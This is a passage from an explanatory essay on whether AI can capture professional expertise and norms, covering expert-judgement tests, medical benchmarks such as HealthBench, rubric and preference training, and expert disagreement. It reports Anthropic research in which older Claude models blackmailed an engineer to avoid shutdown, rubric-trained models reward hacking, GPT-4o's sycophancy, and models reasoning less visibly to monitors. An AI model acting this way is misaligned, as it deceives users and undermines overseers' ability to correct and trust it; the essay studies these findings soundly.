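Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard scoring system for such cases, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and sex. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients met at least one of these criteria.

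| Who was admitted | Share of all patients | Correct decisions | Patients who needed admission and got it | Patients who didn't need it and were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Those scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Those scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score did slightly better than the doctors when the hospital admitted everyone who scored above 1, and it missed hardly any more of the serious cases. A manager looking only at this table might conclude that the doctors added nothing.

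The swaps show that the doctors had information beyond the nine facts. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. For most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both had the same outcome. The swap changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it increased it. If the doctors had had no extra information, each of those 44 swaps would have been equally likely to increase or reduce mistakes, and a result this one-sided would happen less than once in ten billion tries.

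The doctors' extra information may have been ordinary. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. They may not be in the patient's record, but a doctor can ask about them. A hospital could add that question to its form, and a model could then use the answer. So the test shows that the nine facts leave something out, but not that the missing knowledge is tacit or that a machine could never have it.

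To help find out, researchers could ask the doctors what else they consider, add it to the records, and repeat the test with newly matched patients. If the doctors still did better than the swaps after the records included everything they could name, they would probably be using something they could not put into words. But identical pairs become rare as records get more detailed, and Alur and colleagues say their method doesn't work well with very detailed records.

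The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. This was roughly true in the emergency departments, because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. It isn't true of college advisers. An adviser who realises that a student is about to drop out and persuades them to stay makes her own prediction wrong. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which studies college advisers, therefore warns that the test can't establish expertise on its own in such cases. Lawyers and lenders also change the outcomes they predict.

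Even a clear result doesn't mean that the expert should make the final decision. A hospital could instead give the doctor's opinion to a model as one more input. Alur and colleagues think their results support having experts work with an algorithm, which still requires people who know things that aren't in the records.

### Judgements that nobody can check

The hospital could at least find out what happened to its patients, but a scientist deciding whether an idea is worth a year's work may never learn whether another idea would have been better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which tries to reduce the risks from AI systems. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

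Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, and the models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

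Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than guessing, given a margin of error of about 10 points. Those two were among the best models available for other kinds of work, but that strength evidently did not carry over to this task. The test had only 92 pairs, too few to rank the models reliably.

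The human score of 77 percent also needs care, since it describes cases selected because people were likely to agree on them. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53 percent of the time. Discussion did not improve this overall (it was 49 percent afterwards), but among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent. Requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. On a typical pair of proposals, the experts could not predict each other either, and it isn't clear what a model should have learned.

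A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the experts and the model may have lacked the time or material to form a considered opinion.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason.

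Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see results like these as part of a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason for the growth is that when a computer can check the answers, developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward each success. If only an expert can judge the work, each reward takes an expert's time, and another expert might have judged it differently.

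Some who hold this view had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The research group Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general ranking of AI capabilities.

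*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared these with the papers that people in the same areas published in 2026. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions that people went on to explore, but much worse at choosing a concrete way to pursue them, which suggests that the difficulty lies in that choice. The comparison is demanding and not entirely fair, because an agent would lose marks for having a better idea than anyone in the field.

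The most direct reply is to train models on this kind of judgement. Most of the models in these tests had no such training. The models that Gong, Li and Zhou fine-tuned on journals' decisions beat individual editors at predicting where an idea would be published. Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences into the prompt. Adding the examples to the scoring instructions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48 to 54 percent but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51 to 41 percent. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor substitute for judging the proposal. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples might work better, but someone would have to collect them.

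Even with enough examples, a model trained on experts' preferences would learn their fashions along with their insight. People would struggle to tell the two apart where they have no way to find out who was right.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to limit its effects. They don't conclude that the work will stay with people, and they criticise those who treat today's professions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

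### Who answers for the result?

Even if a model could do all of this as well as the best expert, somebody would still have to decide what the system is for, deal with people who want different things from it, and answer for the result. The argument from responsibility is that people should do these jobs, however capable the model is.

Bridgewater's investors had to settle what their system was for when they decided that some financial news was relevant but uninteresting. A model could have suggested an extra label for such news, and the suggestion might have been right. But the system was meant to serve the investors, so they still had to agree to it.

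Conflicts between patients' interests raise a similar problem. A breast screening programme that calls back fewer women spares many women a fright but may miss a few cancers. A model could estimate both effects, interview patients and doctors, and propose a compromise. Some people would still lose out, and they would need someone who could hear their objections and had the authority to change the decision.

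Answering for a result means explaining it, compensating people for harm and accepting a penalty for carelessness. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A chatbot has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Governments could change some of this by law, for example by requiring insurance for AI systems, but somebody would still have to pay for the insurance.

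The best reply is that people can be responsible for work they don't do themselves, as the head of a hospital is for operations she could not perform. So the argument supports keeping people in charge, but it doesn't show that they have to conduct every interview or label every scan.

A person put in charge of an automated system can also have little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame in this situation a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. A radiologist who approves hundreds of a model's diagnoses without time to look at the images would be in this position. To supervise responsibly, people need to be able to tell when the system is wrong, and this often takes the same tacit knowledge that the system was supposed to supply. A hospital that stopped training radiologists because its model was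 better on average might eventually have nobody who could notice a new kind of mistake.

Organisations have a reason to hand over tasks that are easy to check before those that are hard to check. Anthropic has used AI agents to find ways to correct specific faults in AI models, and it considers this work comparatively safe to automate because people can use an objective test to see whether a correction works. On tasks that are hard to supervise, the people checking an agent could miss its mistakes. By the same reasoning, a bank could let a model sort routine documents before letting one decide what makes a borrower trustworthy.

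Appeals to responsibility can also protect a profession more than its clients. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on legal advice from AI as an example of resistance that can hinder progress. If human review catches no mistakes and gives nobody a better chance to appeal, it only adds to the cost. But Alur and colleagues warn that even if their test found no sign that experts knew anything extra, this would not mean they recommend automation, because there are often ethical reasons to prefer a human decision.

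Some limits on machines are temporary, but some decisions should remain with people however capable machines become. A neonatal nurse may notice that a baby looks wrong when the monitor shows no problem, but if a machine became better at this, parents would want the hospital to use it. In cancer screening, people should still choose how many healthy women to call back for each cancer found. A model might make that choice sensibly today, but the women affected would still be entitled to have it made by people who have to justify it to them.

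## How are professional norms and values put into AI systems?

An AI system that advises professionals has to follow their profession's norms, even when people make the final decision. These norms are harder to capture than skill because outcomes don't reveal them. For example, no later event can by itself show that a clinician was wrong to keep a patient's secret.

Suppose a patient tells his psychologist that he keeps imagining hurting his former girlfriend. He says he has no plan, but he knows where she works and has started drinking again. The psychologist asks an AI model whether she should warn the woman. If she does and nothing happens, the warning may have prevented an attack or been unnecessary. Even if good records showed that one in 200 such patients goes on to attack somebody, the psychologist would know the risk, but not whether she should break 200 confidences to protect one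 person.

Professional rules leave psychologists much of the decision about when to break confidentiality. US privacy rules let clinicians disclose what a patient has said if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat". In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use "reasonable care" to protect the intended victim. Neither text explains how imminent a threat must be or what care is reasonable. Psychologists learn this largely from supervisors and colleagues, so much of it is collective knowledge in Collins's sense. The vagueness is useful because nobody could write a precise threshold that suited every patient, but it means a model has to learn what the rules leave out from another source.

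### Writing principles down

The most direct method is for experts to write down the principles. A hospital might tell its model to keep what patients say confidential unless someone is in serious danger, and to advise clinicians to speak to the patient first if that is safe. Developers can put these principles in the prompt or use them in training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against written principles and rewrites them, and the developers then train it on the improved versions. The model therefore learns from the principles as interpreted by another model or an earlier version of itself.

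Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is a long document that gives reasons for most of its guidance. One of its tests is to ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. This is sensible advice, but it only helps a model that already knows how good professionals behave.

In the psychologist's case, a model could know the hospital's rule and the reasons for it and still treat every violent fantasy as a serious danger. It could also miss norms that nobody wrote down because every psychologist follows them. For example, a psychologist who decided to warn the woman would not leave a message about it with her colleagues. People who write principles leave things out for the same reason surgeons do when they teach.

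### HealthBench

Professionals can be more specific if they write a separate rubric for each case. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some came from language models and others from people trying to find models' weaknesses. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or a clinician, and the model writes the reply.

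Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, 48,562 criteria in total. They gave each criterion up to 10 points, or a negative number if it described something harmful. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, and a negative result counts as zero. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading and found that the two agreed about as often as physicians agree with each other.

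A rubric for the psychologist's question might look like this (it is an invented example and not part of HealthBench):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks about plans, weapons and past violence | 10 |
| Advises her to consult a supervisor today | 6 |
| Explains that the law differs between states | 5 |
| Recommends seeing the patient again within days | 4 |
| Recommends keeping a written record | 4 |
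| Gives the number of a crisis line | 3 |
| Tells her to phone the former girlfriend immediately | −8 |

A short answer that met only the top two criteria would score 16 of the 32 possible points, or 50 percent. An answer that met all the positive criteria except the top one would score 22, or 69 percent, even though it left out the questions on which the decision depends.

The rubric gives the model or its testers much more detail than a general principle does. But the expert has to put every criterion into words, and the rubric doesn't show how the criteria depend on each other. A good supervisor would tell the psychologist to find out how dangerous the patient is before worrying about differences between states.

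Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o3 led with 60 percent, while GPT-4o, from the previous year, scored 32 percent. According to The Decoder, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models' unedited answers were better than those of physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes, however, that worst-case scores were about a third lower than the averages, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

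### What the 2026 benchmarks changed

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on the kind of work clinicians ask them to do. Its designers replaced the grader with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and added a penalty of 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a model gains less by mentioning every possible point.

| Who wrote the answers | Score at launch |
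|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

These figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, which also reports that the physicians had unlimited time and could use the web. Current systems probably score higher, because much stronger models have appeared since and OpenAI announced further improvements to its clinical answers in November, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

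Experts often leave things out when they explain their work, and the physicians who wrote the answers may have left out things that the physicians who wrote the rubrics wanted to see. So the models don't necessarily understand medical norms better than physicians do.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer benchmark that comes closer to the psychologist's case. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI built it because earlier tests had mostly covered emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which left a gap in what was known about ordinary conversations. Such tests could easily miss the case of a patient who describes a violent fantasy but denies having a plan. A test of emergencies would reward a model for raising the alarm but show little about whether it could recognise when to keep a confidence.

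### Can a model write the rubric?

Experts have limited time to write rubrics, so developers increasingly use language models to write them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that when models had no special training or reference material, their rubrics shared little wording with human-written ones and were only moderately similar in meaning. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated model-written rubrics for software tasks between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for expert-written rubrics. The models' rubrics sometimes missed unusual situations, where a profession's unwritten norms probably matter most.

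Similar wording doesn't guarantee that two rubrics would have the same effect. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested the effect directly on 105 HealthBench questions. Three models wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the physicians' version. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions and then made the smallest changes it could to each answer so that it met every criterion in the model-written rubric. The researchers then checked whether the answer had also improved on the physicians' rubric. Their measure was:

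Transfer = net number of physicians' criteria gained ÷ number the original answer had failed

For instance, if an answer failed eight of the physicians' criteria and the changes led it to meet one of them, the transfer would be 12.5 percent.

Meeting the model-written rubrics hardly helped. Only the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 produced a gain distinguishable from zero, of 11 percent. But when GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answers to fail the model-written rubrics, the answers also failed 55 to 70 percent of the physicians' criteria they had met before. Model-written rubrics were therefore useful for detecting when an answer had got worse, but poor guides to improving a decent one.

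A likely explanation is that both rubrics include the obvious things, which a good model's answer already covers, so the criteria it fails are the ones each writer added. Skalnes and colleagues changed answers to meet one failed criterion at a time, and found that meeting between 82 and 87 percent of the model-written criteria had no effect on the score under the physicians' rubric. In the psychologist's case, a model would probably include consulting a supervisor but might omit what to say to the patient before warning anyone.

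The physicians' additions may not all be important norms, though. Changing answers to meet the physicians' rubrics did little to raise their scores on the model-written rubrics. The study also didn't compare rubrics that two physicians had written for the same question, so some of what looks like expert knowledge may be one physician's preference.

### High scores for worse answers

A rubric can work well as a test but badly as a training target. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a second model scores each answer against the rubric, and that score is the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the results of training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, this way on medical questions.

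The model was scored on two sets of physician-written criteria from HealthBench: detailed criteria for each conversation, and consensus criteria on whether the answer gets the main decision right, such as stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. After training, its score on the detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

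When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion was that an answer should not bury the advice to get medical help in a long text. Under HealthBench Professional's rules, an answer of that length would lose about 26 points. But cutting the trained model's answers by 42 percent did not change the consensus score, so length was not the main problem.

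The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points. Before any training, they edited the original model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore score higher by adding easy details, as the longer answer to the psychologist would, than by getting a difficult decision right.

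The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give no points for a group unless the answer meets all of them. In the psychologist's rubric, the top two criteria could form a group worth 16 points. The longer answer would then lose the six points for mentioning a supervisor and fall from 69 to 50 percent, level with the short one. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones. Both scores were higher than with ordinary rubric training, but the consensus score was still well below the model's 54.1 before any training.

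*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical questions, but judges of the same kind who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

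About 90 percent of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and about 9 percent depended on being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench was less one-sided, at 76 and 22 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that people can list what an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. This matters for professional norms because many of them require restraint. A psychologist writing a rubric will remember to include the duty to warn but may not think to deduct points for telling the police more than they need to know.

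Both studies trained small models and used language models as judges. A larger model might get the main decision right more easily, but it would also be better at finding ways to collect points.

### Rating answers

Instead of writing criteria, professionals can compare answers. A psychologist reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, without having to explain why. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number, r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

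P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

This can capture norms that the psychologist couldn't state. She might reject a reply because it would frighten the patient into saying nothing more, and the reward model could learn to score similar replies lower without her explaining why. But the model is trained only on her choice, so it may instead learn to penalize the reply's length or confident tone. If psychologists disagree about the patient, the model learns a rough average of their judgments, which may not match what any of them thinks.

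Norms that protect absent people are especially easy to lose. If patients rated the replies, most would probably prefer a model that promised to keep their secrets, and the former girlfriend would not be among the raters. Even an expert can judge only the text of a reply, which may sound considerate and still put somebody in danger. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

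### Keeping a store of decided cases

Courts and ethics committees record their decisions and the reasons for them, and a model can look up cases that resemble a new one. Programs did this long before language models. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, which generated arguments about trade secret disputes by comparing them with earlier ones. Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO later did something similar with the rulings of an American engineering society's ethics board. Today a search program can find the relevant decisions and add them to a language model's prompt.

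For the psychologist, a search would certainly find Tarasoff. A patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom he didn't name but who was easy to identify. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The search might also find Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), in which a young offender said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood and did so after his release. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anybody because he had not threatened an identifiable person.

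The psychologist's patient has identified a possible victim, as in Tarasoff, but has not said that he intends to hurt her. The reasons given in the judgments help the model determine which of these facts matters more. The psychologist can also read the cases and disagree with the comparison, which she can't do with a reward model.

However, cases usually reach a court because something went wrong. If a psychologist rightly kept a confidence and no one was harmed, there is probably no judgment. A model that relied on these cases might therefore recommend warning people too often. It would also learn what clinicians must do to avoid liability, which is less than a good clinician does. A hospital could add its own ordinary decisions to the store, but these would contain the secrets that the hospital is supposed to protect.

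### Teaching a model the reasons

The best evidence on whether a model should learn from examples or from reasons comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in older Claude models. When acting as agents in fictional tests, these models sometimes did something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, to achieve their goals or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in this way in 22 percent of trials.

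The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing. They then tried versions in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values. Finally, they used conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Extra training | Bad behaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 15% |
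| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much material | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the situations were much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had improved the test scores without improving the audit results as much. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without removing most of it.

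The quality of the advice mattered. Claude wrote each reply and then revised it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this revision, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the reward model from their ordinary training to select the best examples of similar dilemmas, the results were even worse than the 15 percent in the table. That reward model was trained on ratings, and the researchers think it scored behaviour poorly in this unfamiliar setting.

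Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and it does not regard the problem as solved. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic (studying what happens inside its models), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Explaining the reasons worked better than the alternatives in one set of experiments, but developers still can't count on a model to apply what it has learned everywhere.

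### Why skill seemed to need examples instead

These results seem to contradict the evidence on skill. A model that Bridgewater's researchers trained on investors' decisions did better than frontier models given the investors' written instructions. Gong and colleagues' models judged research ideas better when they learned from examples than when they reasoned in words first.

The difference comes partly from the tests. The models that learned a skill were tested on new cases like those in their training, while Kutasov and colleagues were most interested in situations unlike the training material. A model trained on thousands of examples may do very well on similar cases without having learned anything that helps with different ones.

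The explanations also took different forms. Bridgewater's investors wrote instructions for a prompt, while Claude trained on thousands of examples that contained explanations, so it learned from examples and reasons together. This suggests that developers should collect both examples and reasons where they can.

Anthropic's experiments didn't involve tacit knowledge. Almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and the reasons were already in the constitution. The experiments show that explanations can help a model apply a norm that somebody has stated, but not that a model could learn from explanations what psychologists have never managed to state, such as how much a patient's drinking should count.

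A fairer comparison would train one model on clinicians' decisions about confidentiality and another on the same decisions with their reasons. Both models would then advise on a different sort of case, such as a patient with epilepsy who refuses to stop driving. Clinicians would judge the advice without knowing which model gave it. If the reasons helped only on the new sort of case, this would support the idea that examples teach the judgement and reasons help models apply it to other sorts of case.

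### Choosing between fidelity and inspection

An institution has to weigh how much of its professionals' judgement a system captures against how easily people can inspect that system. A model trained on decisions or ratings can capture more than written rules, which omit a great deal, but nobody can read what the model has learned. Anyone can read written rules, object to them and ask for a change.

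Courts have the strongest reason to prefer written rules. Defendants must be able to challenge the basis of a decision, and fairness depends partly on consistent treatment, so a court may reasonably accept a cruder rule that everyone can see. Banks have a similar problem when they refuse a loan, because American law requires them to give the applicant specific reasons. A bank may be unable to do so if its model has learned a lender's unspoken sense of who is trustworthy.

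A hospital can rely more on a model's learned judgement as long as the model only advises. A psychologist can reject the advice, and she knows things about her patient that she hasn't told the model. The hospital can still set firm limits in ordinary software, for example by blocking the model from contacting anyone outside the hospital.

Principles lose some of their advantage once developers train a model on them, because people can read the constitution but can't tell from it how closely Claude will follow it. After training on the constitution, models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments gave one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what they themselves believe. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

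The hospital can learn more by testing what the model does. It could write 50 versions of the psychologist's question, each with one detail changed, such as whether the patient owns a gun, whether he has named anyone, or his race. Before seeing the results, clinicians would mark which details ought to change the advice. They might not be able to state their rule, but they could still object if the model gave more urgent warnings about a black patient than about a white one who had said the same thing. The hospital should keep some of these cases from the developers, because a model trained on them could pass without having learned the norm.

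## What happens when the experts disagree?

The clinicians who check a hospital's model may not agree on what good advice is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and how clearly it explained the limits of an AI. They had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and practising on examples.

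The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies. It is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if the ratings depend almost entirely on who gave them. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation for the psychiatrists' ratings was between 0.087 and 0.295 on the eight qualities and 0.269 overall, so only about 27 percent of the overall variation came from differences between the replies. The figure might have been higher if the replies had differed more in quality, because small differences between raters lower the correlation more when the replies are about equally good.

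The psychiatrists agreed least on how well a reply set out the AI's limits. The strictest gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview afterwards, the strictest said that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

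Both psychiatrists could state their rule in a sentence once asked, but nobody could have worked it out from the scores, let alone from their average.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their whole profession. Agreement also depends on what the experts are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the emotional support that AI systems gave. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user said. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts who judged compliance with the EU's AI Act reached 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *AIReg-Bench* describes this result as moderate but too low for strong conclusions.

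### Noise, skill and principle

Experts may disagree because of noise, the day-to-day inconsistency that Goldberg's formulas removed from psychologists' ratings. They may also differ in skill. For example, one radiologist may spot a shadow that another misses. Or they may agree on the facts but disagree on principle about what to do. Averaging reduces noise, and better evidence can show who was right about a shadow, but neither can settle a question of principle.

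Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met one written criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Very little of this was because some physicians were stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgements. The criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance.

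Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know, compared with 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in only 13.4 percent of cases where the medicine was uncertain, so doctors can apparently agree on how to answer a question even when nobody knows the medical facts.

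This doesn't necessarily contradict the psychiatrists' results, because the tasks were different. Judging whether an answer meets one written criterion leaves less room for a personal philosophy than rating its empathy from 1 to 5. Missing information also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest could be noise, but Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure how much because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with abnormal but noncancerous cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

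Experts may also be answering different questions. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cancer cases. One matched the study's reference labels in all 50 and the other in 34, which gave a kappa of 0.553. Seven of the 16 disagreements involved missing clinical information. The first oncologist applied the study's definitions strictly, while the second may have labelled cases according to what they would prefer to do in practice.

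A hospital can separate these causes of disagreement by showing clinicians some cases twice, a few weeks apart, and then adding the missing facts to the cases they still disagree on. If it knows what happened to the patients, it can also check who was right. If two consistent clinicians have the same facts and still disagree, the hospital should ask them what would change their minds.

Finding the best expert and copying only that person may not work. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* trained a separate model on the labels of each of 11 intensive-care clinicians, then tested the models on the same new patients. Agreement between the models was low (average kappa 0.255). The study suggests that "super experts" may not exist in acute care, and recommends checking how well a model can learn each clinician's labels before combining the labels.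 This check would catch clinicians who label at random, but not those who are consistently wrong.

### When the reasons and the verdict conflict

Suppose the hospital's policy allows a psychologist to warn the patient's former girlfriend only if the risk is serious and the law permits disclosure. Three clinicians consider the case.

| Clinician | Is the risk serious? | Are there lawful grounds? | Disclose? |
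|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition has majority support among the three experts, but two of them oppose disclosure, and none has made a mistake in logic. A system built from the conditions the majority accepts would warn the woman, while one trained on the experts' verdicts would not.

This problem, known as the discursive dilemma, is general. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no method of combining people's judgements on connected questions like these can accept every consistent set of views, count everybody equally, treat every question the same way, and still always produce complete and consistent answers.

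The hospital therefore has to choose a method, and the choice affects which mistakes the system makes. Suppose each clinician is right about each condition 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about a given condition with probability:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If both conditions hold, a system that follows the majority's reasons warns the woman with probability 0.784 × 0.784, or about 61 percent. Each clinician would favour warning her with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so a majority would favour it about 49 percent of the time.

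| What is true | Warns if it follows the reasons | Warns if it follows the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 49% |
| Only one condition holds | 17% | 11% |

Following the reasons leads to more warnings, both justified and unjustified. Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to leave the woman in danger or to break a confidence without good grounds.

The dilemma also complicates the advice to train models on examples and reasons together. If a developer takes separate majority votes on the reasons and the verdict, the model will learn from a case in which the risk was serious, disclosure was lawful, and the right answer was to say nothing. It would be better to keep each clinician's verdict with that clinician's own reasons.

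People can escape the dilemma without agreeing completely. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the dilemma disappears if people can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Suppose C comes to doubt that disclosure would be lawful, but no clinician's verdict changes. The clinicians can then be lined up from A, who accepts both conditions, through B, who accepts one, to C, who accepts neither. The majority now thinks that the risk is serious but that there are no lawful grounds for disclosure, which is consistent with its verdict.

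### Voting and talking it over

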